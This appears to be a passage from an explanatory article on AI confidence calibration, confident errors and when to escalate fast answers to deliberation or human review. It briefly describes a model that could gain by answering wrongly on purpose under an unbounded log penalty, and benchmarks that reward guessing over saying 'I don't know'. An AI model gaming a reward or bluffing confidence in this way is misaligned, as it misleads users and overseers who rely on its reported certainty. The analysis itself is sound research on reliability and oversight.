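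A newer model did far worse on much harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis (a branch of mathematics) that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model then gave its probability of solving each one and spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers dropped 13 problems that were badly stated or already solved.

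| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 open problems, but its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51, and stating 50% for every problem would have given a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.35). The probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70, so someone with limited computing time would have done well to start with the problems it rated most likely to be solved.

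The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.91, and even that is too narrow, because some of the solved problems were linked and were solved by the same argument. The gap between 54 and 9 may also overstate the model's usual overconfidence, because choosing problems by one's own noisy estimates tends to favor the ones that were overestimated. But these probabilities are the kind of forecast that escalation needs, because they were made before deliberation started and estimate whether it would succeed.

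### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Reasoning could make a model's confidence more accurate by raising objections to its answer, or less accurate by adding arguments for a wrong one. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models built from the same base models. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

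Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. If a model works out an answer that isn't among the options, that is a strong hint that it made a mistake. In those cases, the non-reasoning models stated 85% confidence instead of their usual 95%.

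When the researchers showed GLM-4 three examples of slow reasoning to imitate, its AUROC on trivia questions rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.03. The cleanest comparison should be between the two modes of Qwen3, a hybrid model, whose AUROC on trivia was 0.81 with thinking and 0.65 without. That result is less convincing because the paper's tables give identical figures in every column for Qwen3's thinking mode and another model, QwQ, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

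They also removed parts of one model's reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence again:

| Reasoning left in place (trivia questions) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| All but the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| All but hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| All but alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives seems to matter more than reasoning about confidence itself. Removing the hedges worsened calibration but improved sensitivity. The model then almost always stated its confidence as 95% or 65%. These figures were too high overall, but its answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% generally wrong.

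More reasoning does not always help. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain when they forced models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was 0.121 at high effort. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets can raise confidence more than accuracy for small models on questions designed to trap them, but does not claim that this holds generally.

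In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess how much confidence climate scientists had expressed in statements from their own reports. The model's overconfidence, meaning how far it overestimated the scientists' confidence, rose from 6% with no thinking to 21% with 384 tokens of thinking. They did not ask the model how sure it was of its guesses, so this result measures something different from Yoon's, though the two seem to contradict each other.

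The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on which confidence signal is used. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the model's answer probability, in one case raising the ECE from 0.05 to 0.20. Michael and colleagues point to a likely reason. Once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the model is almost certain to write "C" next, however weak the argument for it was. Yet reasoning improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 comparisons. A system that uses token probabilities to judge fast answers may therefore need a different signal after deliberation.

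Nearly all these gains come after the model has reasoned, which is too late for deciding whether to reason at all. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterward, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. In Yoon's experiment, the AUROC was 0.69 without any reasoning, and this figure is the closest to what a system would have when deciding whether to deliberate. The AUROC of 0.78 after reasoning applies only to later decisions, such as whether to pass the case to a stronger model or a person.

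### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so nothing in the reward favors stating low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

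reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

To see why accurate confidence pays, suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right. The expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, *q*, equals the answer's chance of being right, *p*. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. The highest possible average reward, *p*², increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

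The Brier penalty is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it has no upper limit, so a model could gain by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0.

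Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
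| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row is what we would expect from a model that states about 100% confidence every time. The model is right 63% of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.37 between its confidence and its accuracy, and its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary training reduced calibration error on the training task because accuracy rose, but it hurt calibration on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training hurts calibration therefore holds only for those other datasets.

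The new reward improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but it improved sensitivity less. On the training task, the ordinary model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new model's stated confidence, although they were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. A designer who has access to token probabilities and only needs to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct might not need the special training for questions like these. On the other datasets, the new model's stated confidence was the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

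Prompting improved calibration much less than training with the reward did. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The specially trained model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that analysis, which more than halved the length of its responses.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a limit to this kind of training. Before training, models almost always state high confidence, going below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces, so a model that almost never states 30% gets little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise as they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward. In their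 main table, however, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after. The ECE was 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on general questions.

To fix this, they first show the model a wide range of confidence levels. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of right answers and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. Adding this step before Damani's reward lowered the ECE to 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on general questions. Used alone, the step improved calibration on general questions but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so a developer who checked only the ECE would have missed that the trigger had become worse.

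Such training can change the kind of errors that remain. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after training, most of a model's errors came with low confidence, so a trigger can catch them.

### The System Switch study

A trigger with a better AUROC should make escalation more useful. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested this in the video game *Doom*. A fast model chooses a command every half second, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or heading for the exit. It gives each option a probability in a single pass. A slower reasoning model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, can take over some of the decisions.

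Bailo first tested the models outside live play, on 600 decisions taken from 42 games. A rule-based program supplied the right answers, so accuracy here means agreement with that program. Five of the fast models had similar accuracy:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC within one kind of situation | AUROC, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
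| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Laya, base | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Clef-Flash | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The two most accurate models had the least informative confidence, and the best-calibrated model, Clef-Flash, ranked in the middle by AUROC. Someone choosing a fast model by accuracy or calibration would have passed over the base version of Laya, which worked best with the reasoning model.

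When Qwen3.6 took over the 30% of decisions in which the base Laya was least confident, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.75. Handing over a random 30% would have given about 0.60, so choosing by confidence added about 0.15. With Kev 9B and Strands Decider, choosing by confidence added nothing. Qwen3.6 alone scored 0.69, so the pair's lead could be chance, but the pair used Qwen3.6, the slower model, for only 30% of the decisions.

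These figures overstate the method's benefit, because Bailo chose the best fast model and the 30% rate on the same questions he used to measure the result. To correct for this, he randomly split the games in half 500 times, made both choices on one half and measured the result on the other. The gain over random deferral was 0.13 in this test, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.18.

The game's fixed order of options also helped, since the right one came first in 41% of the decisions. With shuffled options, the gain on held-out games was 0.08 (0.02 to 0.14), and the combination scored slightly below the reasoning model alone. In both orders, though, fast models with a higher AUROC tended to gain more from deferral. The rank correlation was 0.87 across nine models, each tested in both orders.

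The base Laya's confidence showed which kinds of decision it tended to get wrong, but not which individual answers were wrong. Laya agreed with the rule-based program on 98% of decisions to fight and on none of the decisions to leave. Its confidence was high in fights and low when it should have left, which is enough for a high AUROC overall. Among decisions of the same kind, the AUROC was 0.52, or about chance. The trigger worked by sending whole kinds of situation to the reasoning model, so it would be of little use in a task where the fast model is about equally good at everything.

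The results in live play were weak. In the offline test, Qwen3.6 wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, far too many for a game that needs an answer every half second. Bailo therefore called it only when the fast model stayed unsure for several decisions or the player stopped making progress. In most versions, Qwen3.6's plan then stayed in force for a while. Because the game kept running while it reasoned, a typical plan in these versions was 9 to 29 seconds out of date when it took effect.

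None of the 33 games reached the exit. To test whether the reasoning helped, Bailo replaced it with a fixed command to explore whenever the same trigger fired. With the typed-decisions Laya, both versions covered the same amount of the map on average, and the fixed command opened slightly more doors (9.7 against 8.0). The player died 2.7 times per game with the fixed command and 1.3 times with reasoning, but three games per version are too few to rule out chance. The base Laya, the best model in the offline test, stood still for entire games when it played alone, but it moved when either reasoning or the fixed command was added.

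Part of the problem was missing information. Bailo had told the reasoning model that some doors need keys, but the game's description of the scene didn't say which doors were locked. In 17 of 25 cases where a closed door stopped a plan, the model concluded that it needed a key. A good trigger could not have fixed this, because the extra thinking used the same incomplete description.

This is one author's study of one game, and its rule-based program never counts exploring as the right answer, although the player often needed to explore. The offline result is still useful because it compares triggers on the same decisions with the same reasoning model. It supports choosing a fast model by how well its confidence identifies the cases worth handing to the reasoning model, but it does not show that doing so produces a better player.

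### Why calibration may not carry over

Models usually become less confident as questions get harder, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, they asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. Official life tables supplied the true probability.

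When guesses had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but only 10% of the guesses were correct. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 81% and 92% were correct. Psychologists call this pattern in people, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, the *hard-easy effect*. Reasoning models showed less of it than the others. Training for accurate confidence does not remove it. When Wang and colleagues moved a model trained with Damani's reward to a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39% but its average confidence fell by only 10%.

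Calibration can fail on a harder set even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose a model states either 90% or 60%. It states 90% for 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, on any set of questions. Here is what happens with 1,000 questions from an easy set and 1,000 from a hard one:

| | Answers stated at 90% | Answers stated at 60% |
|---|---|---|
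| Easy set (750 right, 250 wrong) | 450 right, 50 wrong | 300 right, 200 wrong |
| Hard set (250 right, 750 wrong) | 150 right, 150 wrong | 100 right, 600 wrong |

On the easy set, calibration is perfect. On the hard set, answers given with 90% confidence are right half the time and those given with 60% confidence are right 14% of the time, so the ECE is 0.44. The AUROC is 0.70 on both sets. An 80% confidence threshold catches four-fifths of the errors on both, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% on the easy set to 50% on the hard set. A company that chose the threshold using the easy questions would therefore get five times the error rate it expected among accepted answers to the hard ones.

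Relabeling the confidence levels using marked answers from the new questions would fix this failure, but sensitivity can also drop. Wang's model had an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics and 0.69 on general questions, and just shuffling the options lowered the base Laya's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.72. If a model's confidence mainly distinguishes kinds of question, as the base Laya's did, its AUROC will fall toward chance on a set that contains only one kind.

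## What about errors made with high confidence?

Suppose a model is well calibrated, so that answers it gives with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. Out of 600 such answers, about 18 will be wrong. If the system escalates only answers below 95% confidence, all 18 errors reach the user. These are *confident errors*, wrong answers whose confidence is too high to trigger escalation. A threshold of 98% would catch them, but only by escalating all 600 answers, or about 33 for every error.

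Some of these errors are expected, because an answer given with 97% confidence has a 3% chance of being wrong. Overconfidence adds more. If 60 of the 600 answers were wrong, 18 would be expected at 97% confidence and overconfidence would account for the other 42, though nobody could tell which were which. The company can correct for overconfidence by relabeling these answers as 90%, so that they fall below the 95% threshold and are escalated. Relabeling doesn't address the expected errors. To catch those without escalating everything, the system needs information beyond the confidence score.

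### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace plausible falsehoods to both pretraining and post-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts about a person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much is missing from a sample.

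Their proof turns the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier often mistakes errors for valid statements, the model must also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V*/*E* is the ratio of valid answers to plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is only 1/364. If δ is also small and the classifier does no better than a coin flip, the error rate is close to 1.

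*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that good calibration guarantees some errors. Calibration here describes the probabilities a model gives to text, not the confidence it states. A system could avoid falsehoods by answering only from a database and a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

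Post-training leaves many of these errors in place, partly because developers judge models mostly with tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model a confidence target, *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, guessing then beats abstaining when

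*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a target of 50% a wrong answer loses 1 point, and with a target of 90% it loses 9.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also describes human raters' preference for confident answers, which adds to the pressure. These incentives better explain why models *sound* sure than why their probabilities are high. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked confident, but the disagreement among them would have set off a trigger based on repeated sampling. Errors are much harder to catch when the model strongly favors one wrong answer.

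### Strong associations and false premises

In February 2026, social media users shared a question that chatbots got wrong: if someone wants a car washed and the nearest car wash is 50 meters away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The company Opper AI tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred each answer when they had to choose immediately. Six preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the question. The average odds in favor of "walk" ranged from about 9 to 1 for one model to about a million to 1 for another. A trigger based on token probability would not escalate most of these answers.

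The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is fine if it's close. In both cases, the preference for walking fell with distance along a curve of the same shape, but the need to bring the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. The models therefore responded to the relevant fact, but at short distances the association between "near" and "walk" outweighed it. The six models switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at 50 meters because its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 meters away.

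In De Neys's model, this kind of error occurs when a wrong intuition is so strong that no competing intuition comes close enough to cause doubt. Newer AI models still make such errors. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 100 scenarios with an unstated requirement. When the requirement was that something had to be at the destination, the models chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement.

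A model can also accept a false premise in a question. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests involving actions that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected the premise in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The models did worse when a request contained more numbers. The researchers kept requests that had already fooled a strong model, so the failure rates are much higher than we would expect in ordinary use.

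Some models identified the impossibility and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of all cases. These are failures of control rather than monitoring. Because the doubt is written in the response, a trigger that reads the text could find it even if the model's confidence is high.

Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models again, either pointing out the problem or asking about the fact without the original request. More than 90% of the responses were then correct. They conclude that the original request suppresses knowledge the models have. But they tested only cases where the model had already identified the problem, so we can infer little about cases where it hadn't.

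### Errors on questions the model can answer

More direct evidence that models make confident errors despite knowing the answer comes from Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions:

1. Ask a question plainly six times, and keep it only if the model is right every time.
2. Ask it again inside a different framing. In one, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, a student called Alice puts the question to a weaker student, Bob, in text with a few spelling mistakes.
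3. Keep the cases where the model now answers wrongly.
4. Measure the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, or by semantic entropy.
5. Find the threshold that best separates these wrong answers from right ones, and count the wrong answers on the confident side of it.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model and the measure. For the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of errors in the child framing had a probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

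Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors overlapped between the two framings more than randomly chosen errors did. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of errors that occurred in both framings by the number that occurred in either. When they measured confidence by the first token's probability, the overlap was between 18% and 36% for confident errors, compared with 3% to 13% for randomly chosen errors.

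The Alice-and-Bob framing is weaker evidence than the child framing. In its text, Bob only needs to pass and most students get some questions wrong, so a model may be confidently predicting what a struggling student would write. The child framing contains no such hint, and confident errors occurred there too. The study also excludes errors that come from false beliefs, so its 10% to 40% is a share of one kind of error, not of all a model's mistakes.

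### Why repeated sampling misses stable errors

Repeated sampling detects an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives the same wrong answer with probability *q* each time, the chance that *n* samples all agree on it is *q*ⁿ. With ten samples:

| Chance of the wrong answer each time | Chance that all ten agree on it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
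| 99.9% | 99% |

Drawing a hundred samples instead of ten would estimate *q* better, but *q* can be near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Sampling left more confident errors in place than any other filtering method that Simhi and colleagues tried.

The car-wash question shows that an error can be stable across repeated trials and still depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question using the same reasoning template, either alone or inside a longer prompt of the kind a commercial product uses. The model was right in 100 of 100 trials with the template alone, but wrong in 20 of 20 with the longer prompt. Someone who tested only the longer prompt would have seen every trial agree on the wrong answer.

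### Questions that look easy

Early language models often gave the tempting answer to problems like the bat and ball. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new problems modeled on Frederick's three questions and gave them to people and to a series of OpenAI models:

| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
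|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they mostly failed to make sense of the problem. ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning, but it was still right on 88% of the problems when told to answer as briefly as possible, so its fast answers had improved too. Practice may be part of the reason, since the older GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 0% to 78% on problems like the bat and ball after 30 solved examples.

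Models have since caught up with people on broader sets of trick questions. On SimpleBench, which has more than 200 of them, Claude Fable scored 81.9% and a group of nine people scored 83.7%. An earlier claim on the SimpleBench site that people beat every model tested is now crossed out.

High average scores can hide failures on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries, so the test overrepresents known weak spots.

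The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 86%. Small error rates add up, so four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right are all right only 89% of the time.

A trigger based on apparent difficulty would miss these questions, because counting mugs doesn't look hard for a frontier model. A second try might expose some of the errors, because the same five models solved every family at least once. Longer reasoning is less promising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text, since a model that misreads a picture then reasons from that misreading.

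### Rewording the question and checking outside the model

If a model's own confidence can't reveal an error, the system needs another signal. One option is to reword the question and escalate when the answers disagree. This would expose the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, since their study was designed so that the models had answered the plain version correctly. It can fail when the misleading cue remains after rewording, as it did in all six phrasings of the car-wash question.

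Another approach is to tell the model to check the premises. Wu and colleagues added a one-line instruction to verify first that the task is feasible, and it improved the results of both models they tried it on. But all their requests were impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly.

Li and colleagues tested for this problem by pairing each scenario with a nearly identical one in which the hidden requirement doesn't apply. On an earlier benchmark without such pairs, instructing GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first had raised the share of questions it got right in all ten tries from 66% to 75%. On the paired scenarios, the same instruction didn't help the model find real requirements more often, and it raised the share of cases in which the model reported one that didn't apply by 5 percentage points. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and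 model gave a reliable improvement, of 4 points. Gains from telling a model to check its assumptions may therefore just reflect extra caution.

A more rigorous way to reword a question is to ask about the opposite claim. A model that accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect the contradiction without being given the correct answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this check to false claims that two models had both accepted. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent.

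Tools and outside sources can settle some questions however confident the model is. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases they believed were real. Looking up each citation in a court database would have shown that the cases did not exist. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten tries. The correct answer is one, which a line of code can compute.

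The system has to run such checks on every citation or count, because running them only when the model is unsure would miss the errors it makes with high confidence. The checks also cover only what a tool can verify. It is easier to confirm in a database that a case exists than that it supports the lawyer's argument, and the question of whether to walk to the car wash can't be looked up in a database at all.

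### Different models, same mistakes

Checking an answer with a second model works less well the more the two models' errors overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Disagreement between models may still be a useful trigger for escalation. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the best model was wrong and another model right on at least 7.9% of them. Escalating whenever any model disagreed would therefore have caught at least 83% of the best model's errors. It would also have escalated many of the best model's right answers, and it requires running all 15 models on every question.

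Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose a fast model accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims and a more accurate checker accepts 50. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 5 claims, and the checker would catch 95 of the fast model's 100 errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 25 of the same claims, and the checker would catch only about 75 of the errors.

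A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues used simple probes to read each model's verdict from its activations, and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. That difference hardly affected how often the models shared errors. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors (8.9% against 8.4%). In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

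Changing model families helps so little because about half of the shared errors come from the formula's first term, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. A designer choosing a checker should therefore look first for accuracy and then for a different developer. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

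Some pairs of models are better than others. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 shared the fewest failures with the other models, while the weaker open-weight models failed on largely the same requests. People are not fully independent checkers either. When *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems so that the right answer changed, people and 46 open-weight models made similar errors.

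### Stakes and random audits

A system can also escalate according to how much harm an error would do. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, reversing the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues shows that answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For *L* = 9, the threshold is 90%, so the company's 600 answers at 97% confidence all pass. For *L* = 50, it is 98%, so the system escalates all 600, including the 18 errors.

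This rule still relies on the model's confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence would pass without escalation. A flat rule, such as escalating every request to delete customer records, doesn't depend on confidence. But it catches confident errors only in the categories someone thought to list, and it also sends many correct answers to the slower process for checking.

Random audits cover everything else. The company picks some accepted answers at random and has each one checked, however confident the model was. Auditing 60 of the 600 answers would find only about 2 of the 18 errors, so audits are a poor way to catch individual mistakes. They are mainly useful for measuring the error rate among answers that no trigger has flagged. If the true rate were 10% instead of the 3% that the model's confidence implies, an audit of 300 answers would find about 30 errors instead of 9.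 Even an audit that finds no errors has to cover about 100 answers to give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%.

Audits can find more errors if they focus on suspicious answers. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models both accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be shared errors. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, but the detectors they tried scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets that weren't used in training. A company could audit mostly the answers a detector ranks highest, but it would still need to choose some at random, both to estimate the overall error rate and to find kinds of error that weren't in the detector's training data.

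## When is deliberation worth its cost?

Even if a system deliberates every time its fast answer is wrong, most of that deliberation can be wasted, because thinking longer doesn't always fix the error. A model that never learned a person's birthday can't recall it by thinking longer, and many people who are told that "10 cents" is the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem still don't reach "5 cents". Whether to escalate depends on how much the answer would improve with deliberation, how much harm an error would do, and how much time and compute the deliberation would take.

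### The escalation rule

Let *f* be the chance that the fast answer is right and *s* the chance that the answer will be right after deliberation. Let *L* be the loss from an error and *c* the cost of deliberating, both in dollars. That cost includes computation and waiting, and also the reviewer's time if the slower process is a person. The expected cost of each choice is:

- Keep the fast answer: (1 − *f*)*L*
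- Deliberate: (1 − *s*)*L* + *c*

Deliberating is cheaper on average when (1 − *s*)*L* + *c* < (1 − *f*)*L*, which simplifies to

(*s* − *f*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose an error costs $20 and deliberation costs $2:

| Question | *f* | *s* | Expected saving, (*s* − *f*)*L* | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure date | 0.60 | 0.62 | $0.40 | No |
| A long calculation | 0.60 | 0.95 | $7.00 | Yes |
| A short calculation | 0.85 | 0.99 | $2.80 | Yes |

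The model's confidence is the same for the date and the long calculation, so a confidence threshold escalates both or neither. But a model that can't recall the date can't work it out by reasoning, and deliberating would cost $2 to save an expected 40 cents. The short calculation is worth escalating even though the model's confidence is higher for it than for the date. The trigger should therefore be expected improvement, not uncertainty alone. Uncertainty only determines the most that deliberation can save, which is (1 − *f*)*L*.

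*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved the same rule for cascades, in which a small model answers first and may pass the case to a larger one. The paper counts every error as 1, so its cost of deferring corresponds to *c*/*L*, which is 0.1 in this example. The best policy is to defer whenever the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the smaller model's by more than this cost.

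A wrong decision costs only the difference between the expected saving and *c*. Escalating the date question would waste $1.60. Keeping the fast answer would lose $5 on the long calculation but only 80 cents on the short one. Mistakes near the threshold cost little, so a rough estimate of *s* is often good enough.

### When confidence is enough

The oldest version of the rule needs no estimate of *s* at all. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best policy for a pattern-recognition program that may decline to classify an input, or "reject" it. Each rejection has a fixed cost and leads to no further error, as if whoever handled the case next were always right. That is the special case *s* = 1, and the rule becomes

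*f* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

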